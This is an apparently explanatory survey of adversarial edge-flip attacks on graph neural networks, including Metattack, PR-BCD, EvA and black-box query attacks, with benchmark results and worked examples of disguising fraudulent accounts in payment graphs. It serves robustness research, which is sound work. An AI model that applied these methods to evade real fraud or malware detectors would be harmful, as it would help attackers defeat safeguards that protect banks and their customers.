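Suppose δ is (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) after a gradient step and the budget is two. The third-largest entry is 0.3. Subtracting it from every entry leaves (0.6, 0.3, 0, −0.2), and the projection changes the last entry to zero. MiBTack then tests the graph with the first two flips. If they cause a misclassification, it looks for an attack with a single flip. If they don't, it tries three.

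MiBTack moves back and forth across the point where the prediction changes, which can uncover smaller sets of flips that succeed, and it keeps the smallest one it finds. It takes smaller steps as it goes and stops after at most 800 further rounds, or as soon as one flip is enough.

The starting point also matters, because the search can settle on the wrong rival class. For one Cora node, the GCN gave the correct class a probability of 0.857 and the six other classes between 0.004 and 0.055. The class at 0.055 is only slightly more probable than the other wrong classes, so it may not be the easiest to reach. MiBTack therefore tries one flip in favour of each wrong class and begins with the class for which that flip narrows the gap most. In the example with classes A, B and C, it would begin with C and avoid the greedy search's mistake.

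### How few flips were enough

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 randomly chosen test nodes in each of four graphs. After the MiBTack attack, the GCN misclassified all of them. The last column shows the total when they replaced the projected search with a greedy one.

| Graph | Total flips | Flips per target | Average degree in the graph | Total with greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 330 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 385 |
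| Citeseer | 444 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 484 |
| Pubmed | 348 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 357 |
| PolBlogs | 1,961 | 7.8 | 27.4 | 2,038 |

One or two flips were usually enough on the citation graphs. PolBlogs took many more flips per target, but the number was still roughly 30% of the average degree, about the same as on Cora and Pubmed. Looking for good combinations of flips helped only modestly, since the greedy search needed 17% more flips on Cora and less than 10% more on the other graphs.

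Fixing the budget at each target's degree wasted flips. Two projected-gradient attacks that did this each used more than 750 flips on Cora, over twice MiBTack's total, and still didn't mislead the GCN on every target.

The averages may include targets that needed no attack because the GCN had already misclassified them. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy before the attack was lower among easily attacked nodes, so their sample apparently included some of these targets, but they don't say how they counted them. MiBTack's pseudocode stops at one flip, which suggests that each would count as one, but they may have recorded zero. If the GCN had already misclassified 40 of the Cora targets, for example, the other 210 would still average only 1.4 flips in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

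All these counts are upper bounds. A successful attack with two flips proves that two are enough for that target, but MiBTack may have missed a single flip that would also work. It did miss some smaller attacks on Citeseer, where a greedy method made the GCN misclassify all 250 targets with 438 flips in total, six fewer than MiBTack used.

The exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues gives a rough check on MiBTack's averages. If one flip is enough for 79.57% of nodes on Cora and every other node needs exactly two, the average is 1.20, not far below MiBTack's 1.3. On Citeseer, the same calculation gives 1.15, well below MiBTack's 1.8. Some Citeseer nodes may need many flips, or MiBTack may have missed attacks with fewer flips. The two teams trained different models, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

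A GNN that relies less on neighbours takes more flips to attack. APPNP, which mixes each node's own prediction back in, needed 507 flips on Cora, about two per target, and 5,494 on PolBlogs, about 22 per target. This agrees with APPNP's relatively good results under Nettack.

### Degree, confidence and retraining

Zhang and colleagues measured each node's robustness by the number of flips MiBTack needed. On Cora and Citeseer, nodes with more edges tended to need more flips, but degree explained only part of the variation. For many nodes, the attack took fewer flips than half the number of neighbours.

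The model's confidence also only partly indicated how easily a node could be attacked. Zhang and colleagues sorted nodes by robustness into ten equal groups and found that both accuracy and average confidence rose from the least to the most robust group. Relative to its accuracy, however, the GCN was overconfident on the easily attacked nodes and underconfident on the robust ones. A bank that checked only low-confidence predictions could therefore miss some accounts that a single payment can disguise.

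A minimum attack moves the target just past the point where the prediction changes, so retraining the model on the changed graph could undo the attack. To prevent this, MiBTack can require the wrong class to outscore the correct one by a chosen margin. Zhang and colleagues raised this margin in steps up to 0.20 on Cora and Citeseer. The retrained models' accuracy on the targets fell close to zero, but the attacks needed more edge flips. The minimum for an evasion attack may therefore be too low for poisoning, even on the same graph. MiBTack also needed changes before it worked well against defended models.

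### Narrowing the search with graph structure

Even a greedy search spends most of its time on links that turn out to be useless. In *GOttack*, Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) found that several gradient-based attacks often chose nodes in similar positions in the graph.

Alom and colleagues described a node's position by looking at the small connected pieces of five nodes that contain it. A piece can be a chain, a star or another shape, and the node can sit at its end, in its middle or elsewhere. They distinguish 73 positions, called orbits. The attacks favoured nodes found mostly in orbits 15 and 18, at the tip of a chain-like piece and three or four steps from its other end. They argue that such nodes lie on the edge of the graph, far from most targets, and so are likely to belong to other classes if the graph is homophilous. Nodes at the tips of chains also tend to have few links, which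 would make each link count for more in a GCN.

GOttack, an attack by Alom and colleagues, counts how often each node occupies each position, or orbit, and does this only once. For each target, it considers only nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18, then chooses among them with Nettack's surrogate and scoring method. Alom and colleagues reported that GOttack had the highest average misclassification rate over 155 tasks and took about 55% of the time of the fastest competing attack.

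A later test by Ngo and colleagues, a team that includes all of GOttack's developers, was less favourable. GOttack was the best single-flip attack on a GCN for Pubmed, but not for Cora or Citeseer. Nettack had the best average rank over one to five flips in poisoning attacks on four types of GNN, followed by FGA, a gradient-based method. Structural position therefore seems useful for narrowing down the candidates, but it didn't consistently lead to better edges.

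### Small fixed budgets in a recent comparison

Ngo and colleagues ran this test in May 2026 as part of a comparison of seven attacks. They tuned the models as a practitioner would. In each run, they chose 50 correctly classified targets: ten with the highest degrees, ten with the lowest degrees, ten with the largest margins, ten with the smallest margins, and ten picked at random. The attacks were grey-box, so each relied on a surrogate.

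The table gives the share of targets that a GCN with fixed weights misclassified because of one edge flip. L1D-RND is a baseline that chooses nodes by their degree and features, without a surrogate model. PR-BCD is Geisler and colleagues' attack for large graphs, and SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target. Chameleon and Squirrel are graphs with low homophily.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
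|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 21.9% | 24.9% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 29.3% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 44.0% | 47.7% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 23.5% | 34.3% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 23.5% | 13.3% |

On Cora, the optimised attacks succeeded on 26% to 32% of targets, far below the 80% in the exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues. Several differences could explain this. An attacker with only a surrogate can pick an edge that misleads the surrogate but not the real model. Ngo and colleagues also included many targets that are hard to attack, and their models had different training data and settings. Tuning alone changed the success rate by about 15 percentage points on average for one combination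 of attack and model. The claim that one edge misleads a GCN on most nodes therefore holds for an attacker who knows the model and can try every edge, but not for every attacker.

The Squirrel results show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. With one edge flip, Nettack almost never succeeded, but PR-BCD succeeded on about 70% of targets chosen in the same way. Squirrel has an average degree of about 83, so a dense graph doesn't guarantee protection. A GCN is poorly suited to graphs where neighbours belong to different classes, and even its correct predictions there may have small margins.

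The attacks succeeded more often with more flips, but still failed on about half the targets with five. Averaged over all seven attacks and four types of GNN, the success rate rose from 27.8% with one flip to 52.2% with five on the three homophilous graphs, and from 34.0% to 46.9% on the two graphs with low homophily. Retraining the models on the changed graph didn't protect them. With one flip, Nettack succeeded on an average of 27.8% of targets in the homophilous graphs when the weights stayed fixed, and 32.5% when Ngo and colleagues retrained the models.

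On the citation graph of 169,343 nodes, SGA was the strongest of the attacks that finished. It gives a rough idea of how many flips are enough on a graph much larger than Cora:

| Model | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 36.7% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 40.7% | 56.0% | 63.3% | 72.0% | 71.3% |

For the GCN, three flips were enough for just over half the targets, but two more flips added less than three percentage points. GraphSAGE's small drop from four flips to five can't mean that the extra flip weakened the attacker, who could always use only four. These figures also depend on the search method and on random variation between runs. SGA failed on about 40% of the GCN targets with five flips, but a stronger search might have succeeded on some of them.

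### Attacks on predicted links

Some GNNs predict whether two nodes should be linked, for example to recommend friends on a social network. *Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents SAVAGE, an attack that aims to change the link such a model predicts between a victim and the attacker's node. The attacker controls some existing accounts and can create new ones. The attacker then adds or deletes edges among these malicious nodes, and between them and other nodes, until the prediction changes.

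"Sparse" here means that the attacker adds few malicious nodes. Each one can still have many edges, and SAVAGE changed the graph's degree distribution more than the methods it was compared with. If a social network makes it hard to open accounts but easy to send friend requests, the number of malicious nodes may be the more relevant limit. The number of edges matters more when accounts are easy to open but other users must accept each request.

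## How much accuracy can a small share of changed edges cost a whole graph?

In published tests, the stronger attacks lowered a GCN's accuracy by 6 to 50 percentage points when they changed 5% of the edges. The range is wide because the drop depends on the graph, the search method and what the 5% is a share of. Randomly changing 5% of the edges usually lowers accuracy by less than one point.

### Why many targets are harder than one

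An attacker who wants many errors can't simply attack each node separately and combine the flips, because flips can undo each other. Take three fraudulent accounts like the one in the earlier example, each with its own two accomplices. A payment to an honest-looking account with one earlier link is enough to disguise any one of them. But each new link raises the honest-looking account's degree, so it contributes less to all its neighbours:

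| Fraudsters linked to the same honest-looking account | Its contribution to each | Each fraudster's sum | Fraudsters disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.866 | −0.169 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.750 | −0.053 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.671 | 0.026 | 0 |

Each of the three payments works alone, but together they achieve nothing.

An attacker can also waste the shared budget by dividing it badly. Suppose one account needs five flips to be misclassified and three others need one each. A budget of three flips can produce three errors if it goes to those three accounts, but none if it all goes to the first. On Cora-ML, 5% of the edges is 399 flips, and the number of ways to choose them from about 3.9 million pairs of nodes has more than 1,700 digits.

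As a rough yardstick for the results below, 399 flips on Cora-ML would make the model misclassify 14% of the nodes if each flip caused exactly one error. Zhang and colleagues found that single targets on Cora took an average of 1.3 flips each, and at that rate the figure would be 11%. Neither figure is a strict limit, since an edge can affect several nodes within two hops.

### Metattack: differentiating through training

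*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first global poisoning attack on GNNs. The method, usually called Metattack, chooses edge flips by their effect on a model trained afterwards. Nettack avoided this calculation by keeping its surrogate's weights fixed.

Training starts from random weights and repeats the step

W(t+1) = W(t) − α ∇L_train(W(t), A)

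where L_train is the error on the labelled nodes and α is the step size. The graph A appears in every step, so the final weights depend on it. If L_atk is the error the attacker wants to raise, its rate of change with respect to an edge has two parts:

dL_atk/dA = ∂L_atk/∂A + (∂L_atk/∂W) · (dW/dA)

An edge has a direct effect when the weights stay fixed and an indirect effect through its influence on the weights. Only the direct effect matters in an evasion attack. Metattack computes both by applying the chain rule back through 100 training steps. The result, called a meta-gradient, has one number for each pair of nodes.

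The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so Metattack first trains a surrogate model and treats its predictions as the true labels. It then flips the edge with the most promising meta-gradient, retrains from new random weights, and repeats until it has used the budget. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget requires 399 training runs. Metattack also rejects flips that would isolate a node or noticeably alter the degree distribution.

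Zügner and Günnemann trained an ordinary GCN on the attacked graphs and measured its accuracy on the unlabelled nodes:

| Share of edges changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 71.5% | 93.6% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 70.8% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 75.5% | 65.4% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 61.4% | 73.9% |

Metattack barely changed accuracy on the two citation graphs when it flipped 1% of the edges. When it flipped 5%, accuracy on Cora-ML fell by about eight points, a little over half the drop that one error per flip would produce.

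Most of this damage came through the weights. When Zügner and Günnemann left out the second part of the formula, the same budget on Cora-ML lowered accuracy only to 82.8%. They also tested a simple baseline called DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), which randomly removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. DICE had access to every true label, yet accuracy was still 82.0%. About 71% of Metattack's flips on Cora-ML added an edge between classes, so linking nodes from different classes explains part of the damage, but the choice of nodes clearly matters too.

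### When the graph becomes a handicap

On Citeseer, about 188 edge flips, equal to 5% of the edges, were enough to make the GCN do worse than logistic regression, a simple classifier that used only the nodes' features. The same happened to a column network, another kind of GNN.

The attack made both GNNs less accurate than logistic regression, but they had been only slightly more accurate before it. The GCN fell from 71.5% to 65.4% and the other GNN from 71.7% to 67.8%, so logistic regression must have scored between 67.8% and 71.5%. The graph had therefore been adding less than four points to the GCN's accuracy, and losing six left the GCN less accurate than a model that ignores the graph.

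### Swapping the clean and attacked graphs

An attacked graph could hurt predictions by giving the model bad weights during training or by giving nodes bad neighbours at prediction time. To separate these effects, Zügner and Günnemann trained one model on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on an attacked version with 25% of its edges changed. They then ran each model on both graphs.

| | Predicting on the clean graph | Predicting on the attacked graph |
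|---|---|---|
| Trained on the clean graph | 85% | 83% |
| Trained on the attacked graph | 52% | 49% |

The damage was almost entirely in the model's weights. A bank in this position would have to retrain its model, because restoring its records alone would help little.

Metattack chose its edge changes to disrupt training, so the 83% doesn't mean that a GCN with clean weights can withstand changes to a quarter of the graph's edges. Attacks designed for fixed weights do far more harm with fewer flips.

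### PR-BCD: searching a small sample of the pairs

Metattack and projected gradient descent both store a number for every pair of nodes, which limits them to graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. Such an attack on Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, takes about 20 GB of memory.

Geisler and colleagues avoided this with projected randomized block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD, which considers only a small sample of the pairs at a time:

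1. It draws a block of b pairs at random and gives each a flip probability of zero.
2. It runs the GNN with these probabilities as fractional edges, computes the gradient for the b pairs only, and adjusts the probabilities to raise the attack loss.
3. It projects the probabilities so that they add up to no more than the budget.
4. It keeps the pairs that still have a positive probability and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, it replaces the weakest half of the block.
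5. After a set number of rounds it stops drawing new pairs and fine-tunes the probabilities. It then samples several sets of full flips and returns the one that does the most damage.

Apart from what the GNN itself uses, the attack needs memory that grows with the block size b, not with the square of the number of nodes. The block has to be larger than the budget, so in practice this memory is proportional to the number of edges.

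On a large graph, most node pairs never enter the block. The attack can still work well because many different links can lower a GCN's accuracy, and the search needs to find only some of them. On Cora-ML with 10% of the edges changed, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for projected gradient descent over all pairs. On larger graphs, a small block weakened the attack, though running it for more rounds helped.

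The largest graph that Geisler and colleagues attacked globally was Products, with about 2.4 million nodes. A full matrix of its node pairs would take up 24 TB. Changing roughly 2% of the edges, or more than a million flips, pushed the GNN's accuracy below 60%, about the level of a neural network that ignores the graph. They also attacked a graph of 111 million nodes, but only one target node at a time.

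PR-BCD was designed for evasion. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) used the same sampling to make poisoning attacks feasible on larger graphs.

### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so attackers maximise a smooth substitute. For years the usual choice was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. It works well for a single target, but in a global attack much of the budget can go to nodes the model already misclassifies.

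With two classes, an attack that lowers a node's probability for the correct class from 0.10 to 0.01 raises its cross-entropy by 2.3, although the model had already misclassified the node. Lowering another node's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 creates a new error but raises the loss by only 0.2.

Geisler and colleagues proposed the tanh margin instead. It takes the classification margin, measured before the softmax, and passes it through tanh, a function that is steep near zero and flat far from it. The table shows how quickly each loss rises as that margin shrinks:

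| Node | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already wrong | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Barely right | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Confidently right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the node that is already lost, while the tanh margin pushes hardest on the one closest to changing.

Ignoring the misclassified nodes only partly solves the problem. Geisler and colleagues did this with a masked cross-entropy, which doubled the drop in accuracy in a greedy attack on Pubmed but hardly helped projected gradient descent. Once the model misclassifies a node, the gradient no longer strengthens the flips responsible, while the projection keeps shrinking them to stay within the budget. After a few rounds, the model classifies the node correctly again. The tanh margin still gives such nodes a small push, which keeps them misclassified.

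They also proved that attacking nodes in order of margin, smallest first, is optimal if the targets' neighbourhoods don't overlap and the number of flips a node takes depends only on its margin. The three fraudsters who share one honest-looking account violate the first condition. Differences in degree violate the second, since two nodes with the same margin can take different numbers of flips.

### Spending the budget only on weak nodes

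A loss function steers the budget indirectly towards nodes that are easy to attack. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces the partial graph attack (PGA), which picks those nodes before the search begins. The researchers compared five properties of a node as predictors of whether an attack would succeed. In most cases, degree and classification margin predicted success better than the other three, which measured the node's position in the graph.

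PGA uses both as filters. It first drops nodes with very small margins, because the attacker doesn't have their labels and the model may already misclassify them. From the remaining nodes, it picks targets with relatively few edges and relatively small margins. When adding edges, it considers only links to nodes that the model places in some target's second most probable class. It then ranks the candidate flips by gradient, using a surrogate GCN, and applies the highest-ranked ones in batches.

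The filters did find weak nodes. When the 314 targets they selected on Cora-ML were attacked one at a time, 269 were misclassified after one added edge and another 44 after two. On Cora, PGA with a 5% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.0% to 66.3% when it targeted weak nodes, but only to 75.5% when it targeted robust ones.

At the same budget on Cora-ML, PGA lowered the GCN's accuracy to 62.6%, compared with 69.2% for PR-BCD. A version of PGA that picked its targets at random still lowered it to 67.4%, so part of the gap must come from how PGA chooses flips, not only from its choice of targets.

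Accuracy fell much further on Pubmed, from 79.2% to 30.0%. Changing 5% of Pubmed's edges allows about 2,200 flips, and the filters selected only 692 targets, so PGA had more than three flips for each. The same percentage can therefore allow many more flips per target on one graph than on another.

The flips were chosen to mislead a fixed model, but they worked about as well when Zhu, Chen and colleagues retrained the models on the attacked graphs. After retraining, the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was 62.4%, almost the same as with fixed weights. Metattack's flips, by contrast, worked only through retraining.

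### EvA: evolving a set of flips

In global attacks, gradients also miss interactions like the one between the three fraudsters, because they estimate the effect of each flip separately. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack of the same name that avoids gradients and tests whole sets of flips with a genetic algorithm.

EvA keeps a population of candidate attacks. Each candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, no longer than the budget. EvA applies each list to the graph, runs the model, records its accuracy, and keeps the lists that leave the lowest accuracy. To create a new list, it draws a few candidates at random, takes the best as a parent, and repeats this to find a second parent. It then joins part of one parent to part of the other, which is called crossover. For example, crossing (a, b, c, d) with (e, f, g, h) in the middle gives (a, b, g, h).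 Mutation then replaces some of the pairs with random ones.

EvA's mutations are partly random, but one end of each new pair must be a node under attack that the model still classifies correctly. EvA stores each candidate as a short list, so memory grows with the population size times the budget.

Dai and colleagues had already used genetic search as a baseline in 2018, and it had done poorly. Akhondzadeh and colleagues traced most of EvA's improvement to its objective. On Cora-ML with a 5% budget, a search that used cross-entropy and unrestricted mutation left a GCN with 78.9% accuracy. Better mutation alone lowered this to 72.5%. Replacing cross-entropy with accuracy, which is possible because EvA doesn't need a gradient, lowered it to 54.0%. Both changes together lowered it to 53.0%.

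The next table compares EvA with PR-BCD on the same GCN and graph. The weights were fixed, and the researchers trained the model on only part of the graph so that it couldn't have memorised the test nodes' original edges.

| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested on a tenth of the nodes and set the budget as a percentage of the edges touching those nodes, not of all edges. A random tenth of the nodes touches about 19% of the edges, so a 5% budget on Cora-ML is only about 75 flips, or 1% of the whole graph. These results therefore shouldn't be compared directly with Metattack's 5%.

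By the same arithmetic, EvA caused roughly one error per flip at this budget, and PR-BCD one for every two flips. When each node was attacked separately, PR-BCD did better with a single flip, but EvA did better with more. With up to ten flips, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes in Cora-ML and EvA on two. This fits the explanation that gradients miss interactions between flips, which can't occur when there is only one.

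EvA's advantage was smaller on other graphs. On a graph of computer products sold together on Amazon, it left accuracy 4.3 points lower than PR-BCD did with a 1% budget, but 1.9 points lower with 10%, a difference within the variation between runs. On the citation graph of 169,343 nodes, the basic version of EvA didn't beat PR-BCD with a 1% budget. It lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 66.9%, while PR-BCD lowered it to 66.3%.

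A graph of that size has too many possible flips for random changes to find the best ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore split the nodes under attack into groups and attacked the groups in turn, giving each a share of the budget in proportion to its edges. This lowered accuracy to 61.1%. Splitting the nodes also made PR-BCD considerably stronger, though EvA was still stronger.

### What EvA costs

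EvA has to evaluate the model once for every candidate in every generation, so a population of 1,000 evolving for 500 generations would take half a million evaluations. PR-BCD ran for 500 rounds on the large citation graph, with one evaluation and one gradient calculation per round. The whole attack, including training the model, took less than two minutes.

An attacker with a copy of the model can speed EvA up by combining many changed graphs into one large graph and evaluating them together. This doesn't reduce the number of queries, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that making so many may be unrealistic in some attacks. EvA doesn't need the model's parameters, but to measure accuracy it needs the correct labels of the nodes under attack, or a good guess at them.

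The extra computation makes the attack stronger. On Pubmed, EvA kept improving with a larger population and more generations, while PR-BCD gained little from larger blocks or more rounds. This makes EvA more useful to a defender who wants to know how bad an attack could be than to an outsider who has to pay for each query.

### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

Zhu, Chen and colleagues ran several attacks on Cora-ML with the same 5% budget. The gradient-based attacks used a surrogate model to choose which edges to flip, and the table shows the real models' accuracy after the attacks.

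| Attack | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Random flips | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DICE | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| Projected gradient descent (tanh margin) | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| PR-BCD | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| PGA | 62.6% | 70.2% |

Every row uses the same model and budget, and only the quality of the search differs. Someone who tested the GCN only with random flips would conclude that it is robust to changes in 5% of its edges. The last row gives only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack.

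An attack that is strong in one test can be weak in another. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran PGA in their setting, it did worse than PR-BCD. At a 10% budget, a GCN on Cora-ML kept 64.6% accuracy under PGA and 58.5% under PR-BCD. PGA's reliance on a surrogate may be part of the reason. A single attack is therefore a poor test of a new model, even if that attack recently had the best published results.

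A weak attack can even rank models' robustness in the wrong order. GAT looks more robust than the GCN against every optimised attack in the table above, but those edge flips were chosen using a surrogate GCN. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran EvA directly on each model, with a budget of 15% of the edges at the attacked nodes, accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 37.7% for the GCN and 9.4% for GAT. PR-BCD also did more damage to GAT than to the GCN in that test, but it left GAT with 39.9% accuracy, about four times as much as EvA did.

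## What can an attacker do without the model or full access to the graph?

An attacker who has never seen a GNN's weights can still mislead it, either by attacking a similar model or by querying the real one. Attackers with neither option have done much less damage in tests. The damage also depends on which edges the attacker can change. In the single-edge attack by Finkelshtein and colleagues, for example, an attacker who could flip any edge in the graph did far more damage than one who controlled a single randomly chosen node.

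### Attacking a copy of the model

"Black-box" attackers can differ greatly in what they know. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that many black-box attacks assume the attacker knows the type of model or the true labels.

Flips chosen to mislead a surrogate model often mislead the real model too, as Nettack's did, because both models have learned to base their predictions on the same neighbours.

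The flips transfer less well when the two models use the graph differently. In *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022) used a projected-gradient attack designed for a GCN to change 10% of the edges in Cora-ML. The attack lowered the GCN's macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each class equal weight, by 11.4%. It lowered the scores of two methods that aren't GNNs by much less: 1.4% for node2vec, which represents nodes using random walks, and 1.1% for label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges. Random flips did more damage to both (6.4% and 4.1%).

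### Querying the model for scores

An attacker who can query the model doesn't need a surrogate. Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, assumed that the model returns a score for every class and that the attacker knows which nodes the target is linked to. They treated the attack as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines and learns only the payout of the one he plays. Each set of edge flips corresponds to a machine, and querying the model reveals its payout.

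The attack keeps a weight for every possible edge flip at the target. In each round, it shifts the weights slightly in a random direction, makes the flips with the highest weights and queries the model once. It then moves the weights in that direction if the target's margin is negative, or in the opposite direction if the margin is still positive.

Wang and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with 50 queries and a default limit of five flips. Dai and colleagues' 2018 attack, which uses reinforcement learning, needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar results. Wang's success rates are higher than the 52% average that Ngo and colleagues found with five flips on the same three graphs, but Ngo's targets included many that are hard to attack.

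Wang and colleagues also proved a limit on the attack's regret, which is the total loss over all queries minus the total if the attacker had used the best set of flips every time:

Reg(T) = Σ L(s_t) − T · L(s*) ≤ constant × √N × T^(3/4)

Here T is the number of queries, N the number of nodes, s_t the flips tried in query t, and s* the best possible flips. L is essentially the target's margin, so the attacker wants it to be low. Dividing the bound by T gives a bound on the average regret per query. This shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many queries.

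The evidence for the attack comes from the experiments, because the bound is of little use for an attack with 50 queries. If the constant is one, the average regret on Cora could be as high as 20, although a margin between two probabilities can only range from −1 to 1. The bound would fall below one only after more than seven million queries. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue.

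In these experiments, the attacker could query the model on a changed graph without changing the real one. On a live payment network, the attacker might have to make the payments first. The limit of five flips applies only to the final graph, so fifty queries with five flips each could involve up to 250 flips, and the attacker can't erase a payment that didn't help.

### Attacks on whole graphs

Queries are easier when the attacker owns the whole graph. Some GNNs classify an entire graph, such as a molecule or a computer program, instead of a single node. A malware author could test many versions of a program on a scanner before releasing any of them.

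*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) attacks such models using the scores they return. Bayesian optimisation is a way to search with few tests. The attack fits a simple statistical model to the results of earlier queries and uses it to choose the most promising changed graph to try next. It first looks for a single flip that works, and adds another only if it finds none within the queries allotted to the first.

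In a graph of n nodes, the attacker could make at most 0.03n² flips, with 40 queries for each permitted flip. A graph of 30 nodes would allow 27 flips and 1,080 queries, so the limit wasn't sparse. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on collections of film collaborations (IMDB-M), proteins (PROTEINS) and scientific collaborations (COLLAB).

| Attack | IMDB-M | PROTEINS | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
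| Random search | 47.4% | 19.5% | 67.0% |
| Genetic search | 47.8% | 14.9% | 58.6% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 45.2% | 10.8% | 35.4% |
| Gradient method (white-box) | 39.3% | 50.6% | 36.7% |

On PROTEINS, even random search caused the model to misclassify most graphs, which suggests that the budget was generous. The choice of flips mattered much more on COLLAB. The gradient method used the model's weights but did far worse than random search on PROTEINS, another sign that gradients can be poor predictors of what happens when a whole edge is added or removed.

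Random and genetic search found their first successes with fewer queries because they used the whole edge budget from the start. The Bayesian attack needed more queries for its first successes but tried small changes first. An attacker can therefore make fewer queries by changing more edges, or the reverse. Wan and colleagues also tested a random search that added one flip at a time. On some tasks its final success rate was close to that of the full Bayesian attack, but it needed more queries and more flips.

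### When the model returns only a label

Many services return only a label, without a score, so the attacker can't tell whether a flip that leaves the label unchanged has brought the model closer to a mistake.

*A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacks a model that reveals only its predicted label by measuring the distance to the point where that label changes. The attack assigns a number to every possible edge flip and makes the flips whose numbers are 0.5 or more. It scales all the numbers up together until the label changes, and combinations that need less scaling are more promising.

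The distance alone doesn't determine how many edges change. With two possible flips, for example, (0.61, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.5) are about equally far from zero, but the first pair flips one edge and the second flips two. The attack therefore also accounts for how the total is spread over the flips.

On NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds, the attack misled the model on about 92% of test graphs, compared with about 75% for the reinforcement-learning attack by Dai and colleagues. It changed 4.33 edges on average, while random changes took about ten times as many. Mu and colleagues describe the limit in this test as 10% of a graph's edges, but their formula uses the number of node pairs instead. For a compound with 30 nodes and 32 edges, 10% of the edges is three changes, while 10% of the pairs is 43. The average of 4.33 is therefore a better measure of how sparse the attack was than the 10%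 limit.

Mu and colleagues point out that attackers often pay for each query, and that an attack allowed to change fewer edges usually needs more queries. Their method uses a single query to determine whether a small adjustment to the perturbation helps or hurts the attack. On a collection of film-collaboration graphs, this reduced the number of queries to 13.9% of what the attack needed otherwise.

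### When the attacker sees only the graph

Xu and colleagues argue that attackers often can't even query the model. Their example is a bank's credit-risk model that only staff can use. A customer who wants a better score can't query it and doesn't know what kind of model it is.

The STACK attack needs only the graph's links. A GCN's matrix Â belongs to a family of matrices that differ in how they adjust for degree. They all have the same eigenvalues, numbers that describe how signals spread through the graph. STACK searches for the link flips that change these eigenvalues most, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of the matrices the model uses.

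The next table shows how much a GCN's macro-F1 fell when attackers changed 10% of all edges. Telecom is a graph of 34,210 phone users linked by calls, where the task is to find fraudsters.

| Graph | Random flips | STACK | Gradient attack that knows the GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2.0% | 5.3% | 11.4% |
| Citeseer | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| PolBlogs | 1.9% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Telecom | 1.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

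STACK did at least twice as much damage as random flips, but the damage was modest for so many changes. On the telecom graph, 10% of the edges is about 18,800, far more than a few fraudsters could plausibly control.

The last column probably understates what an attacker gains by knowing the model. On PolBlogs, the informed attack did worse than STACK, although an informed attacker could have used STACK's flips. Stronger white-box attacks, such as PR-BCD, also exist.

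Xu and colleagues also report that STACK lowered macro-F1 by an average of 29.5% in whole-graph classification when the attacker could change 20% of the edges. But random flips lowered it by 26.0%, so most of the damage came from the number of changes. The attack in *Structack* (Hussain, Duricic and colleagues, 2021) also uses the graph's structure, measuring how central nodes are and how similar they are to each other.

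### When the attacker can reach only a few nodes

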